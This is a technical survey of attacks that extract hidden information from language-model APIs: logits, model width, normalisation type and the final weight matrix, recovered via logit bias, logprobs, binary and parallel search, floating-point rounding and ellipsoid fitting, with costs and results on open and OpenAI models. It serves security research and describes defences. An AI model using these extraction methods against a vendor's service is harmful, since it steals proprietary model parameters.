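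Carlini and colleagues describe two ways that others dealt with the problem. Justin Chiu's openlogprobs, a library for this kind of extraction, starts with a small bias for the whole vocabulary and raises it only for tokens that have not yet appeared. Hayase and colleagues started with a rough estimate of each token's logit and set the bias to match. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the method needed 0.64 queries per logit instead of the theoretical 0.2, because the attacker sometimes had to repeat a query with a different bias. The reference-token method needed 0.25 and was far more precise, since it never computes 1 − P′.

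Finlayson's note describes a cheaper method for finding only the most likely tokens, using negative bias. The first call reveals the top k tokens, and a large penalty on those tokens reveals the next k, so finding the top n takes n/k calls. If the known tokens have a total probability of S and the penalty practically removes them, a new token that appears with probability p′ had an original probability of p′(1 − S). Latitude's five tokens had an S of about 0.6, so a token that then appeared at 3% would originally have had 1.2%. Because OpenAI limited each request to 300 biased tokens, this method could reach only a little beyond the 300th token.

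### One logprob and a bias of −1

If a vendor returned only the top token's logprob and allowed only biases of 0 or −1, an attacker could no longer push an unlikely token to the top to read its logprob. Carlini and colleagues show that the attacker could still recover the full output distribution, because lowering one token's logit slightly increases the probability of every other token.

A bias of −1 on token t shrinks its weight to 1/e of what it was. The total weight falls, and the top token's share of it rises by an amount that depends on how likely t was. If y is the top token's logprob without the bias and y′ is its logprob with it, then

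p_t = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

Any unbiased token whose logprob is visible can replace the top token in the formula, so Latitude's figures can test it too. The bias of −1 on " Paris" raised the logprob of " par" from −2.04 to −1.72, which implies that " Paris" originally had a probability of 43%. The same calculation with " France", " The" and " fr" gives 40%, 42% and 36%. The true probability was 41%, so errors of a few hundredths in the logprobs moved the estimate by up to five percentage points.

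Rare tokens are much harder to measure. If t has a probability of one in a million, the bias changes the top token's logprob by only about 0.0000006, roughly ten times the smallest step a 32-bit number can represent near −0.9. Nearly all tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so the method's precision is poor, though it takes only one query per logit.

### Searching without logprobs

If the API returns no logprobs, an attacker can still set the temperature to zero and see which token, R, has the largest logit. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recovers the entire distribution from these outputs. For each token i, its algorithm searches for the smallest logit bias that makes the model output i instead of R. That bias equals the difference between their logits, z_R − z_i.

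The algorithm doubles a small trial bias until token i becomes the top token, which gives an upper limit, and then narrows the range by binary search. In the earlier example, the gap is 8. Suppose the attacker knows that it lies between 4 and 16 and tries biases of 10, 7, 8.5 and 7.75 in turn. Token i becomes the top token at 10 and 8.5 but not at 7 or 7.75, so the gap is between 7.75 and 8.5. Each query halves the range, so narrowing it from 100 to one millionth takes 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million for 100,000 tokens. Each request biases only one token, and the searches are independent, so the attacker can run them in parallel.

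Morris and colleagues tested the binary search algorithm on a simulated API, using their own copy of Llama 2. They compared it with sampling many outputs at random and counting how often each token appeared. They judged both methods by how well another model could reconstruct a hidden prompt from the recovered distribution, and binary search produced useful results with fewer queries. Sampling measures rare tokens poorly, since a token with a probability of one in 100 million appears about once in 100 million samples. Binary search takes roughly the same number of queries for a rare token as for a common one.

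Some APIs return the top token's logprob but don't let the bias change it. The attacker can then search for the smallest bias that makes another token the top choice. Subtracting that bias from the original top token's logprob gives the other token's unbiased logprob. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's API offered everything this requires.

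The search can't reach a token whose logit is below the top one by more than the largest permitted bias. Carlini and colleagues note that negative biases on the leading tokens extend the range somewhat. They rarely needed this, because for most models, every token's logit was within 100 of the top one on the prompts they used.

### Searching for many tokens at once

Binary search is slow because each reply only tells the attacker whether token i won, which is at most one bit of information. Carlini and colleagues get more from a reply by biasing up to N tokens together. If token k wins, then

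z_k + b_k ≥ z_j + b_j

for every other token j, so one reply yields a whole set of inequalities.

The attacker keeps a lower and an upper limit for each token's logit relative to the top token. In the simpler version, the attacker chooses biases that would make all the tokens tie if every logit were halfway between its limits. The winning token's logit must therefore be higher relative to its midpoint than the other tokens' logits are relative to theirs. The attacker combines these new inequalities with the earlier ones to tighten all the limits.

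Inequalities can be chained. If A's logit exceeds B's by at most 2, and B's exceeds C's by at most 1, then A's exceeds C's by at most 3. Finding the tightest limit for every token is therefore a shortest-path problem on a graph, where each inequality is an edge between two tokens and its constant is the edge's length. Standard algorithms solve it in about N³ steps for N tokens. For 300 tokens, this takes at most about as long as the API takes to reply.

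Setting each estimate halfway through the token's range is a poor choice because it makes the API's reply easy to predict, so the attacker learns little from it. The attacker already knows that the top token's relative logit is zero by definition, so that token can't exceed its estimate, while each of the other 300 tokens has about an even chance of exceeding its own. The API therefore almost never returns the top token, and it returns tokens with wide ranges much more often than those with narrow ones.

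The improved version, which Carlini and colleagues call one-of-n, places the assumed value much nearer the upper limit, about 98.1% of the way up the range when N = 300. If a logit is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, each token has a 1.9% chance of exceeding its assumed value. The chance that none of the 300 does is 0.981³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 301, so the top token now wins about as often as it would if all 301 tokens were equally likely to win. This change reduced the number of queries per logit from 5.4 to 3.7 and improved precision.

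Carlini and colleagues calculated how much further such methods could improve. Locating a logit within a range of size B to a precision of ε takes log₂(B/ε) bits of information. A reply that names one of about N tokens supplies at most log₂ N bits, so no method can use fewer than

log₂(B/ε) / log₂ N

queries per logit. For B = 100 and N = 300, this is about 0.81 + 0.12 log₂(1/ε), or 3.0 queries for 18 bits after the binary point. One-of-n is close to this limit. The calculation assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range, which real logits are not. In particular, the softmax bottleneck makes most of them depend on the rest, and an attacker who already knows the output subspace can use this to get below the limit.

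Carlini and colleagues measured the precision of all six methods as the average number of bits on which the recovered and true logits agreed. The last column applies their rates to a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Method | Logprobs returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries per full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| All k places | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
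| Bias of −1 or 0 | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Parallel search, halfway points | None | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Parallel search, one-of-n | None | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

The reference-token method recovers almost all of the 24 significant bits in a 32-bit number. Without any logprobs, the best attack needs about 15 times as many queries and recovers 5 fewer bits of precision. The method that reads a single logprob is less precise than any of the searches. Repeating queries could make it more accurate, but would raise its figure of 1.0 query per logit.

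### When the same query gives different results

All these methods assume that sending the same request twice gives the same result. Finlayson and colleagues found that this was not true of OpenAI's API. They suggest that the company may have been running several copies of the model on different hardware, which would produce slightly different numbers. They model the API as choosing at random from n fixed outputs for each prompt. An attacker who combined logprobs from different copies would get a list that no copy had computed, and it would generally lie outside the output subspace.

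Latitude's figures, from years earlier, may show the same problem. The bias on " Paris" should not have affected the gap between " The" and " fr", but the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.10. Rounding to two decimal places can explain a change of at most 0.02, so the two replies probably came from slightly different calculations.

The solution is to leave the two most likely tokens unbiased. Bias on other tokens changes both of their logprobs by the same amount, so the gap between them is the same in every reply from a given copy of the model. The attacker sorts the replies by this gap and combines only those that match. Two of the k logprobs in each reply are used to identify the copy, which leaves k − 2 for new tokens. With n copies, on average one reply in n comes from the copy the attacker wants, so a full output takes about nv/(k − 2) calls. With four copies and k = 5, that is about 133,000,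 compared with 25,000 for a consistent API.

This works if the API has a small number of distinct outputs. It would fail if the vendor added fresh random noise to every reply, because no two gaps would match. Searches without logprobs can't sort replies, and they become unreliable once the range they are narrowing is as small as the differences between copies.

### Filling in the rest from the output subspace

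The number of queries needed by every method so far grows with v. Finlayson and colleagues reduce this to growth with d for an attacker who already knows the output subspace, because about d known values determine the rest of a new output, as in the toy model.

The attacker stores d independent full outputs. For a new prompt, the attacker measures d + 1 tokens with any of the earlier methods, then subtracts the logprob of one reference token from those of the other d to remove the unknown L. After doing the same to the stored outputs, the attacker finds the combination of them that matches the new measurements and uses it to fill in the missing values. A softmax turns the result into probabilities.

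Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with v = 100,000, d = 4,096 and k = 5. They assumed four copies of the model for the inconsistent API, and a maximum bias of 100 and a precision of one millionth for binary search. The last column is the estimated price of collecting d full outputs, which is enough to determine the subspace.

| Method | Calls, in general | Calls per output | Price of the subspace |
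|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search, no logprobs | v log(B/ε) | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| All k places | v/k | 20,000 | $410 |
| Reference token | v/(k − 1) | 25,000 | $512 |
| Inconsistent API | nv/(k − 2) | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Subspace shortcut | proportional to d | 800 | – |

The figure for binary search is too low because it is based on eight calls per token, the base-10 logarithm of 100 divided by one millionth. Binary search halves the range each time, so it needs the base-2 logarithm, or about 27 calls. This raises the total to 2.7 million calls per output and the price of the subspace to about $55,000. The figure of 800 for the shortcut is based on five new tokens per call. With the more stable reference-token method it would be about 1,000, still roughly 24 times cheaper than measuring the whole vocabulary.

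The shortcut can't be used to find the subspace itself. Knowing that all outputs lie in some 4,096-dimensional subspace does not tell the attacker which one. The attacker can learn how one token relates to another only from outputs in which both were measured. The attacker therefore has to recover the first d outputs in full, which takes about 102 million calls with the reference-token method. After that, each new output takes about 1,000 calls. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could do the initial work and publish the result for everyone else to use. The result would remain valid until the vendor changed the last layer.

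An attacker who wants only the width d needs slightly more than d tokens per prompt instead of all v, which reduces the total to about 4.2 million calls with the same model and method.

The shortcut also makes APIs without logprobs much easier to exploit. With it, binary search has to cover only 4,096 tokens, which takes about 110,000 queries instead of 2.7 million. Finlayson and colleagues argue that once somebody has found the subspace, vendors can't count on slow searches to protect them. They did not combine their shortcut with the parallel search of Carlini and colleagues. At 3.7 queries per logit, the combination would need about 15,000 queries, fewer than the reference-token method needs to recover a full output with logprobs.

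Nazir and colleagues later used the same idea without collecting the first d outputs. To recover hidden prompts, they needed the information in the full distribution but not every token's probability. The logprobs of d + 1 fixed tokens, measured relative to one of them, are a linear transformation of the hidden vector h. If the transformation is invertible, these logprobs contain the same information as the full distribution. Based on Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, this meant about 4,600 logprobs instead of 100,277.

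The results support the claim that the compression loses little or no information. On Llama 2, a model trained on the compressed values recovered 27.0% of hidden prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for an earlier model that received all 32,000 logprobs. Using the first d tokens in the vocabulary worked less well than using a random set of d + 100, probably because some of the first d have nearly dependent rows in W. The equations then barely distinguish some directions, so small measurement errors become large ones. The same problem would affect anyone using the shortcut to reconstruct a full distribution.

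### What rounding reveals

In exact arithmetic, none of these methods can recover the additive constant shared by all the logits. Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal this constant, even when the API returns only the winning token.

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so large numbers are stored less finely than small ones. The gap is u, about two millionths, just below 32 and 2u just above it.

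Chen and Gong give an example with two tokens whose logits are either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875, which produce identical probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4 + 0.75u to the second's, so in exact arithmetic the second token would win by 0.75u in both cases. In the first case, the second token's total is 32 + 0.75u, which the computer rounds down to 32, creating a tie that the first token wins if the software breaks ties in its favour. In the second case, the second token's total is 31.875 + 0.75u, which rounds up to 31.875 + u, so the second token wins and the attacker can distinguish the two cases from a single reply.

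The full attack begins with a binary search for the difference between two tokens' logits and a few queries to find which token wins ties. It then raises both logits together towards a power of two and searches for the point where the rounding changes, which reveals their original values. This takes at most 52 queries if the server uses 32-bit arithmetic, the logits stay the same between queries, and the attacker knows their approximate range. Once the attacker has one actual logit, they can calculate all the others from the known differences.

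Chen and Gong tried an adaptive version on 128 prompts with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and it succeeded on all of them in each of three widely used programs for running language models. In another experiment, they extracted the whole 512-by-64 last layer of a small model, up to a change of basis, from winning tokens alone. Logprobs give the rows of W only relative to their average, and the recovered constants supply the missing part. A server can prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before it adds the bias. An API as inconsistent as the one Finlayson and colleagues encountered would also make the attack harder, because the attack relies on differences of a few millionths.

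Rounding can reveal a model's numeric precision even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues start from the fact that the 20 logprobs in one reply are all logits minus the same L. They search for a constant that, when added back, turns all 20 into numbers that a given format can represent exactly. A coarse format has so few such numbers that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. With one API call per model, they found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format. BF16 numbers have only 8 significant bits, fewer than the 18 that Carlini and colleagues' best search can recover.

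## Controlled tests on open-weight models

Some organisations publish their models' weights, including W. Researchers can attack such a model as if W were secret and then compare the recovered values with the true ones. These tests show whether the mathematics holds in real networks despite rounding error, and how precise the recovered values are. They are a poor guide to the cost and noise of attacking a commercial service, because researchers run the models on their own machines, with no charge per token, no query limit and no other customers.

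### Width and final layer

Carlini and colleagues illustrated the width attack on Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with a hidden dimension (d) of 2,048. As they added random prompts, the number of large singular values rose until about 2,048 prompts and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

They then ran the full attack on six models. The last column shows the error of a random matrix, about 0.02, divided by the error of the recovered matrix.

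| Model | Precision | True d | Recovered d | Error in W | Random error ÷ error in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32-bit | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 32-bit | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16-bit | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 | 670 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 | 250 |
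| LLaMA 65B | 16-bit | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 | 400 |

For five of the six models, the recovered width is exact or off by one. An attacker could usually correct such small errors, because designers nearly always choose a width that is a multiple of a power of two. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 64 gives the true width for all six models, including GPT-2 Small, which has the largest error.

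The attack yields WG, whose entries look nothing like those of W, so the two matrices must be aligned before the error can be measured. Carlini and colleagues used the true W to find the G that brings them closest together, then took the root mean square (RMS) of the remaining differences. A real attacker could not do this and would not need to, since it only scores the result.

The alignment has d² adjustable numbers, but they can explain only a small part of the close match. When d random columns are fitted to a column of W, they account on average for a fraction d/v of its squared length. This fraction is highest for LLaMA 65B among the six models, at 8,192/32,000 or about 26%, and even there the alignment would reduce a random matrix's RMS error by only 14%. The attack's error is 400 times smaller than the random matrix's.

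Carlini and colleagues describe the random error as more than 100 to 500 times their own, but the ratios for the two GPT-2 models are only 50 and 33. This does not necessarily mean that the attack worked less well on GPT-2, because the RMS error is in the same units as the weights and will be larger for a model with larger weights.

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues ran a similar test on smaller Pythia models, with widths from 512 to 1,024. They prompted each model with single tokens and collected somewhat more outputs than its width. For every model, the singular values dropped sharply exactly at the position equal to its width.

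Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the output subspace is specific to one model. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from the copy of Pythia-70M saved at step 120,000 and tried to reproduce it as a combination of outputs from one model at a time. This worked only with outputs from the same copy. Outputs from the copies saved just before and after it left large errors, as did outputs from other Pythia models. A recovered subspace therefore describes a model's last layer at one point in training, and further training soon makes it out of date.

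### The eleven missing dimensions of GPT-2 Small

The attack gave 757 dimensions for GPT-2 Small instead of 768. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues recorded the model's hidden vectors directly for 10,000 queries, which an outside attacker could not do. At the model's default precision, the vectors spanned only 757 distinguishable dimensions. In 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far smaller than the rest.

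So GPT-2 Small barely uses about eleven of its dimensions, and at ordinary precision rounding errors hide them. The attack correctly counted the directions visible in the outputs. This count matters for predicting the model's outputs, but estimating the number of parameters requires the full 768. The difference is only 1.4%, and none of the other five models showed a comparable gap.

### Detecting the normalisation layer

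The test for LayerNorm checks whether subtracting one output from all the others lowers the rank by one, so it depends on a single singular value among hundreds or thousands. Carlini and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, and on LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm.

The attack always worked with 32-bit arithmetic. At lower precision it needed two changes: subtracting the average of all the outputs instead of a single output, and computing this average at low precision before switching to 64 bits for the SVD. Using the average does not affect the argument, because the average of points on a flat surface also lies on that surface. With these changes, the singular value at position d dropped for GPT-2 and Pythia but not for LLaMA.

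Every open RMSNorm model they knew of also lacked bias terms, so the test might have been detecting biases rather than the type of normalisation. They therefore tried Gopher-7B, which has both RMSNorm and biases, and whose architecture is public but whose weights are not. The value did not drop, which is the correct result for RMSNorm. It did drop in the logprobs they had collected from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This fits what is known of GPT-3, whose design comes almost entirely from GPT-2.

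### Quantised models

Quantising a model to store each weight in 8 or 4 bits adds errors that might have hidden the gap in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same width from the same number of queries each time.

This is probably because a quantised W still has d columns, so the outputs still lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, though a slightly different one. Quantising the earlier layers changes the hidden vectors, but they still have d entries. Only errors in or after the final multiplication can move an output off the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues add in their 2025 study of ellipsoids that developers generally leave the last layer unquantised anyway.

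The test covered one model and only its width. It does not show how precisely an attacker could recover W from a quantised model.

### Fitting the ellipsoid

The tests so far recovered W only up to an arbitrary matrix G. Fitting an ellipsoid to the outputs narrows G to a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues did this successfully on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. Finlayson and colleagues then studied how well the method works and how far it could scale.

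They first tested a randomly initialised model without ε, the small constant in its normalisation layers, and recovered the parameters with errors below 10⁻¹⁵, about the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. They then tested a trained model with 1 million parameters, a d of 64 and an ε of 0.00001. On small models like this, ε moves the outputs far enough inside the ellipsoid that Carlini and colleagues' fitting method sometimes returned a different kind of surface.

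An algorithm that can return only ellipsoids solved this problem. The fitted ellipsoid's centre and the directions and lengths of its axes closely matched the values computed from the true weights. The axes were slightly too short, as expected, because the points lie inside the surface. Using more outputs improved the fit until the error caused by ε dominated. The normalised vectors had lengths much closer to 1 in a Llama 3 model with a d of 4,096 than in the small model, so ε should cause less error in the Llama model.

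They also checked four much larger open models, including OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 3 8B, by computing each model's ellipsoid from its published weights. Each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipsoid than other models' outputs did. Large models therefore have the structure the attack needs, but the hard part is finding the ellipsoid without the weights.

Collecting enough outputs is expensive. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price from what OpenAI charged on 16 September 2025:

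| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 131,327 | – |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (estimated upper limit) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

The numbers of outputs are for an ellipsoid with d − 1 dimensions, as in a model with LayerNorm. They grow with d², and each output requires about d logprobs, so the price grows with d³. It grows slightly faster for large models, because the attacker runs out of one-token prompts and has to pay for longer ones. The price for gpt-3.5-turbo is sensitive to the model's width, which OpenAI has not published. If the width were 4,096, the same scaling would give about $103,000. Anyone can download Llama 3, so the last row only illustrates what an attack on a secret model of that size might cost.

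The attacker would then have to fit the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues timed this on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256 and extrapolated with a sixth-degree polynomial. They estimated that fitting the ellipsoid for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, but they warn that this figure is only meant to give an intuition. Such a model's width of 8,192 is 32 times the largest dimension they timed, which multiplies the running time by about a billion. They also tried graphics processors, which did not have enough memory for large models, and approximate methods, which lost too much accuracy.

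The barrier is much lower for babbage-002, which was OpenAI's smallest and cheapest generative model. Many people could afford $1,056. If time grows with d⁶, fitting its ellipsoid would be about 23,000 times faster than for a width of 8,192, taking weeks to months instead of millennia. Memory would still be a problem because the equations contain about 1.4 trillion numbers, which take up 11 terabytes at 64-bit precision.

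### Recovering the constant that softmax hides

Chen and Gong limited themselves to much less information than the researchers above. They could add biases of up to 100, the limit OpenAI had used, but see only the winning token. As described earlier, rounding let them distinguish logits of 30 and 28 from 29.875 and 27.875, although softmax turns both pairs into the same probabilities.

To get from this to the exact logits, the attacker has to adapt binary search, which works only if the answer switches once. Here, the winner stays the same on one side of the true value but follows a repeating four-step pattern on the other. With at most three extra queries, the attacker finds where in the pattern the true value lies, and then tests only every fourth candidate. Among these candidates, the winner switches just once.

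Chen and Gong tested the attack on 11 models from seven families, with 14 million to 4 billion parameters, using 64 prompts for each model. The attack needs to know roughly how large the logits are. In the simplest version, they chose one range for each model by looking at its true logits on eight other prompts, which an outside attacker could not do. The logits fell within the chosen range for 504 of the 704 prompts, and the attack recovered all 504 exactly. Of the other 200, it gave a wrong answer for 103 and no answer for 97.

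A better version tries many ranges, rejects any answer that conflicts with earlier replies, and moves on to another token if no unique answer remains. On saved logits from the same prompts, it succeeded in 632 of 704 cases and never gave a wrong answer. It failed on all 64 prompts for Pythia-160M and 8 for BLOOM-560M. The attack works by pushing logits past a power of two, and in these cases the next power of two was more than 100 away, beyond the limit on bias. When Chen and Gong raised the limit to 256 for Pythia-160M and 160 for BLOOM-560M, the attack succeeded in all 704 cases. A cap on bias can block the attack, but a cap of 100 blocked it only in these 72 cases, which came from two of the 11 models.

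With logits stored in the lower-precision 16-bit BF16 format and a known range, the attack took 11 to 15 queries instead of 46 to 50 because it had fewer possible values to search. This holds as long as the server still adds the bias in 32-bit arithmetic.

Chen and Gong also ran the attack through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for serving language models. With a single range, it succeeded in 301 of 384 cases and gave wrong answers in the other 83. A version that tried two ranges succeeded on all 128 Qwen3-0.6B prompts in each program, averaging about 119 calls per prompt, including checks and retries. When the attacker knows the range, 52 calls are enough.

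#### A whole output layer from winning tokens

The attack extracted the last layer of TinyStories-260K, a model with 260,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64. It was not given the width, but found it correctly in all three runs, though only with more than 64 prompts. It succeeded with 72 prompts, while with 64 or fewer it returned either a width of 1 or an inconclusive result.

After alignment, the recovered matrix differed from the true one by at most four parts per million. The RMS error is about a millionth with the constants and would be 0.189 without them. The constants also let the attacker predict the average logit for new prompts.

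This took about 1.37 million replies for 96 prompts, or 14,300 per prompt. Less than 2% of the replies were used to find the constants. The rest were used in ordinary binary searches for the differences between logits, which take far more replies with a vocabulary of 100,000. Chen and Gong acknowledge that these searches account for most of the replies and leave larger vocabularies for future work.

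#### Why a live service would be harder

Commercial servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the last digits of the logits. Chen and Gong ran two Pythia models with batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The top token without bias never changed, but the logits moved by up to five of the smallest steps that 32-bit numbers allow. The attack recovered the logits for all 16 prompts at batch sizes of 1 and 4, but the values differed between the two sizes for 15 of the prompts. On a busy server, an attacker's queries could be processed in batches of different sizes, so the value the attacker is searching for would keep changing.

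Repeating queries helps when the logits stay fixed but some replies are wrong. In a simulation with 10% of replies wrong, asking each question once succeeded in only 17 of 2,520 attempts. Taking the majority of nine replies raised this to 2,411. Repeating each question until the evidence was strong enough raised it to 2,502 and needed fewer replies, about 243 per attempt. None of these methods can correct for logits that change between queries.

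Chen and Gong ran all their tests on machines they controlled, and they say finding out how common the leak is in deployed services would require separate measurements. An attacker would first have to work out at what precision a service stores biases, in what order it performs its calculations, whether its logits are stable, and roughly how large those logits are.

#### Subtracting the maximum first

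Subtracting the largest logit before adding any bias turns both pairs in the example into 0 and −2, so adding a bias can't distinguish them. Chen and Gong tested this on saved logits from two models, using copies of the logits that differed only by a constant. Without the subtraction, the same biases produced different winners in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons between copies. Subtracting the maximum before adding the bias eliminated these differences, but subtracting the maximum afterward left all 2,578.

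The fix hardly changes ordinary use of logit bias. None of 9,216 random sets of biases changed which token scored highest. When Chen and Gong deliberately chose biases that gave two tokens nearly equal scores, the top token changed in 369 of 3,168 cases. In all 369, the original calculation had rounded the two scores to an exact tie. Developers would still need to be careful with repetition penalties, another common setting, because their effect can depend on the constant that the fix removes.

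The fix does not hide the differences between logits, so attacks that need only those differences still work. Chen and Gong were preparing to report the leak to the developers of all three serving programs.

### Tests without logit bias

If an API does not support logit bias, an attacker cannot choose which tokens' logprobs to see. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still estimated the widths of 32 open models using only the logprob of each token the model produced.

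NightVision sends the same prompts repeatedly at a temperature of 2, so that unlikely tokens appear more often. The prompts are odd mixtures of scripts and symbols, so no next token is especially likely. The results form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, with many gaps where a token never appeared. NightVision removes rows and columns until no gaps remain, then estimates the model's width, d, from the singular values of the remaining table. That table must still have more than d token columns.

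The estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exact for 4 of the 32 models and within 10% for 12, but the worst were off by 49% to 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, even a million samples per prompt did not reveal enough of the 4,096 dimensions, and the estimate was far too low. The method typically used about 400 billion tokens for one model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as the attack by Carlini and colleagues that uses a single logprob and a bias of −1. The gap is probably larger for finding only the width. Their calculation assumes that the older attack measures the whole vocabulary for every prompt, although slightly more than d tokens would be enough. With a v of 100,000 and a d of 4,096, measuring only that many tokens would make the older attack about 24 times cheaper. They also counted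 NightVision as successful once its estimate was within 30% of the true value. However, their calculation leaves out the repeated queries that the older attack might need because of its poor precision.

They also estimated the number of layers and parameters from response times, a side channel that Carlini and colleagues had ruled out. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, and given an accurate width, these estimates were off by about 53% on average.

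Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, considered an API that lists tokens from most to least likely but gives no probabilities. Such a list still contains information about W. If token A ranks above token B, then

(w_A − w_B) · h > 0,

where w_A and w_B are the tokens' rows in W. A full ranking gives one such inequality for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and these imply the inequalities for all other pairs. From full rankings, Finlayson and colleagues recovered the last layers of open models approximately, which showed that an attacker does not need logprobs. The attack fails if the API lists only the top k tokens and k is small enough.

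## Measurements on production models

Both 2024 groups also tried their attacks on models OpenAI was selling at the time. Carlini and colleagues had the company's permission and its help in checking the results, while Finlayson and colleagues worked independently of the company and had to judge their own results.

### Five models that OpenAI checked

Carlini and colleagues attacked the five production models for which they had advance permission. OpenAI offered all five on 1 January 2024. Ada and babbage belonged to the GPT-3 family, babbage-002 was another small model, and the other two were versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. The group used only the repeated-token version of the reference-token method, because trying the others on the live API would have cost considerably more.

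| Model | Width | Queries for width | Cost | Error in W | Queries for W | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | 0.0005 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | 0.0007 | under 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | not attempted | under 4 million (estimate) | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | not attempted | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
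| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | not attempted | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the group also compared the recovered matrices with the real weights, after the same kind of alignment as in the open-weight tests. The errors were close to those for the two GPT-2 models. Ada has a vocabulary of about 50,000, so its last layer has some 51 million entries. Recovering that layer up to the unknown matrix G cost $4.

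The paper is inconsistent about the other three matrices. According to the text, both attacks worked on all five models, but the table of results marks full extraction as not implemented for babbage-002 and the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, "to preserve security of the weights". The table is more likely to be right, since the abstract and the group's announcement report extracting the full last layer only for ada and babbage. The estimate of 4 million queries for babbage-002's matrix also looks like a misprint, because it is the same as the estimate for the width alone, although the cost is six times higher.

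At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. They published the widths of the other three models, judging that this would do no harm because OpenAI had since retired them. Readers cannot infer the missing widths from the query counts in the table, because at four logits per query, 40 million queries would be enough for any width up to about 12,600.

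The upper bounds on the number of queries are the same for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, but attacking the 1106 version cost four times as much. Token overhead could explain most of the difference, if each query took two tokens on the instruct version and nine on the 1106 version.

The group deleted its data afterwards. When they later thought of the test for LayerNorm, they no longer had the logprobs from the GPT-3.5 models, so they could run it only on ada and babbage. They also wrote that the attack applied to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, whose APIs had the necessary settings, but they published no measurements of either.

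### Measuring gpt-3.5-turbo from outside

Finlayson and colleagues measured a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, between 1 and 19 February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs using their method of sorting the replies of an inconsistent API, then computed the singular values.

The values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650. For the open Pythia models, the drop had come exactly at the true width. Finlayson and colleagues took the new figure as an upper limit and guessed that the real width was 4,096. They gave two reasons:

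- Widths are traditionally powers of two, and 4,096 is 2¹².
- Errors in the data can only add dimensions. An output that a bug has corrupted will normally lie outside the output subspace, so each one raises the rank by one. With 504 corrupted outputs, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

Model widths are not always powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. These numbers are multiples of a large power of two, which is a much looser requirement. The measured range contains one such number, 4,608, which is 9 × 512. It is also the only multiple of 64 in the range, and rounding to a multiple of 64 gave the correct width for all six open models in the controlled tests.

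Errors can make a model look wider than it is, but the argument from errors requires a lot of them. If the width is 4,096, at least 504 of the nearly 6,000 outputs were corrupted, or about one in twelve. That is possible, since the method pieces each output together from tens of thousands of replies, and replies from different copies of the model could have slipped through the sorting. But Finlayson and colleagues did not identify any corrupted outputs, and a width of 4,608 would explain the drop without them. The drop is also not a strict upper limit on the width, since a model can look narrower than it is, as GPT-2 Small did.

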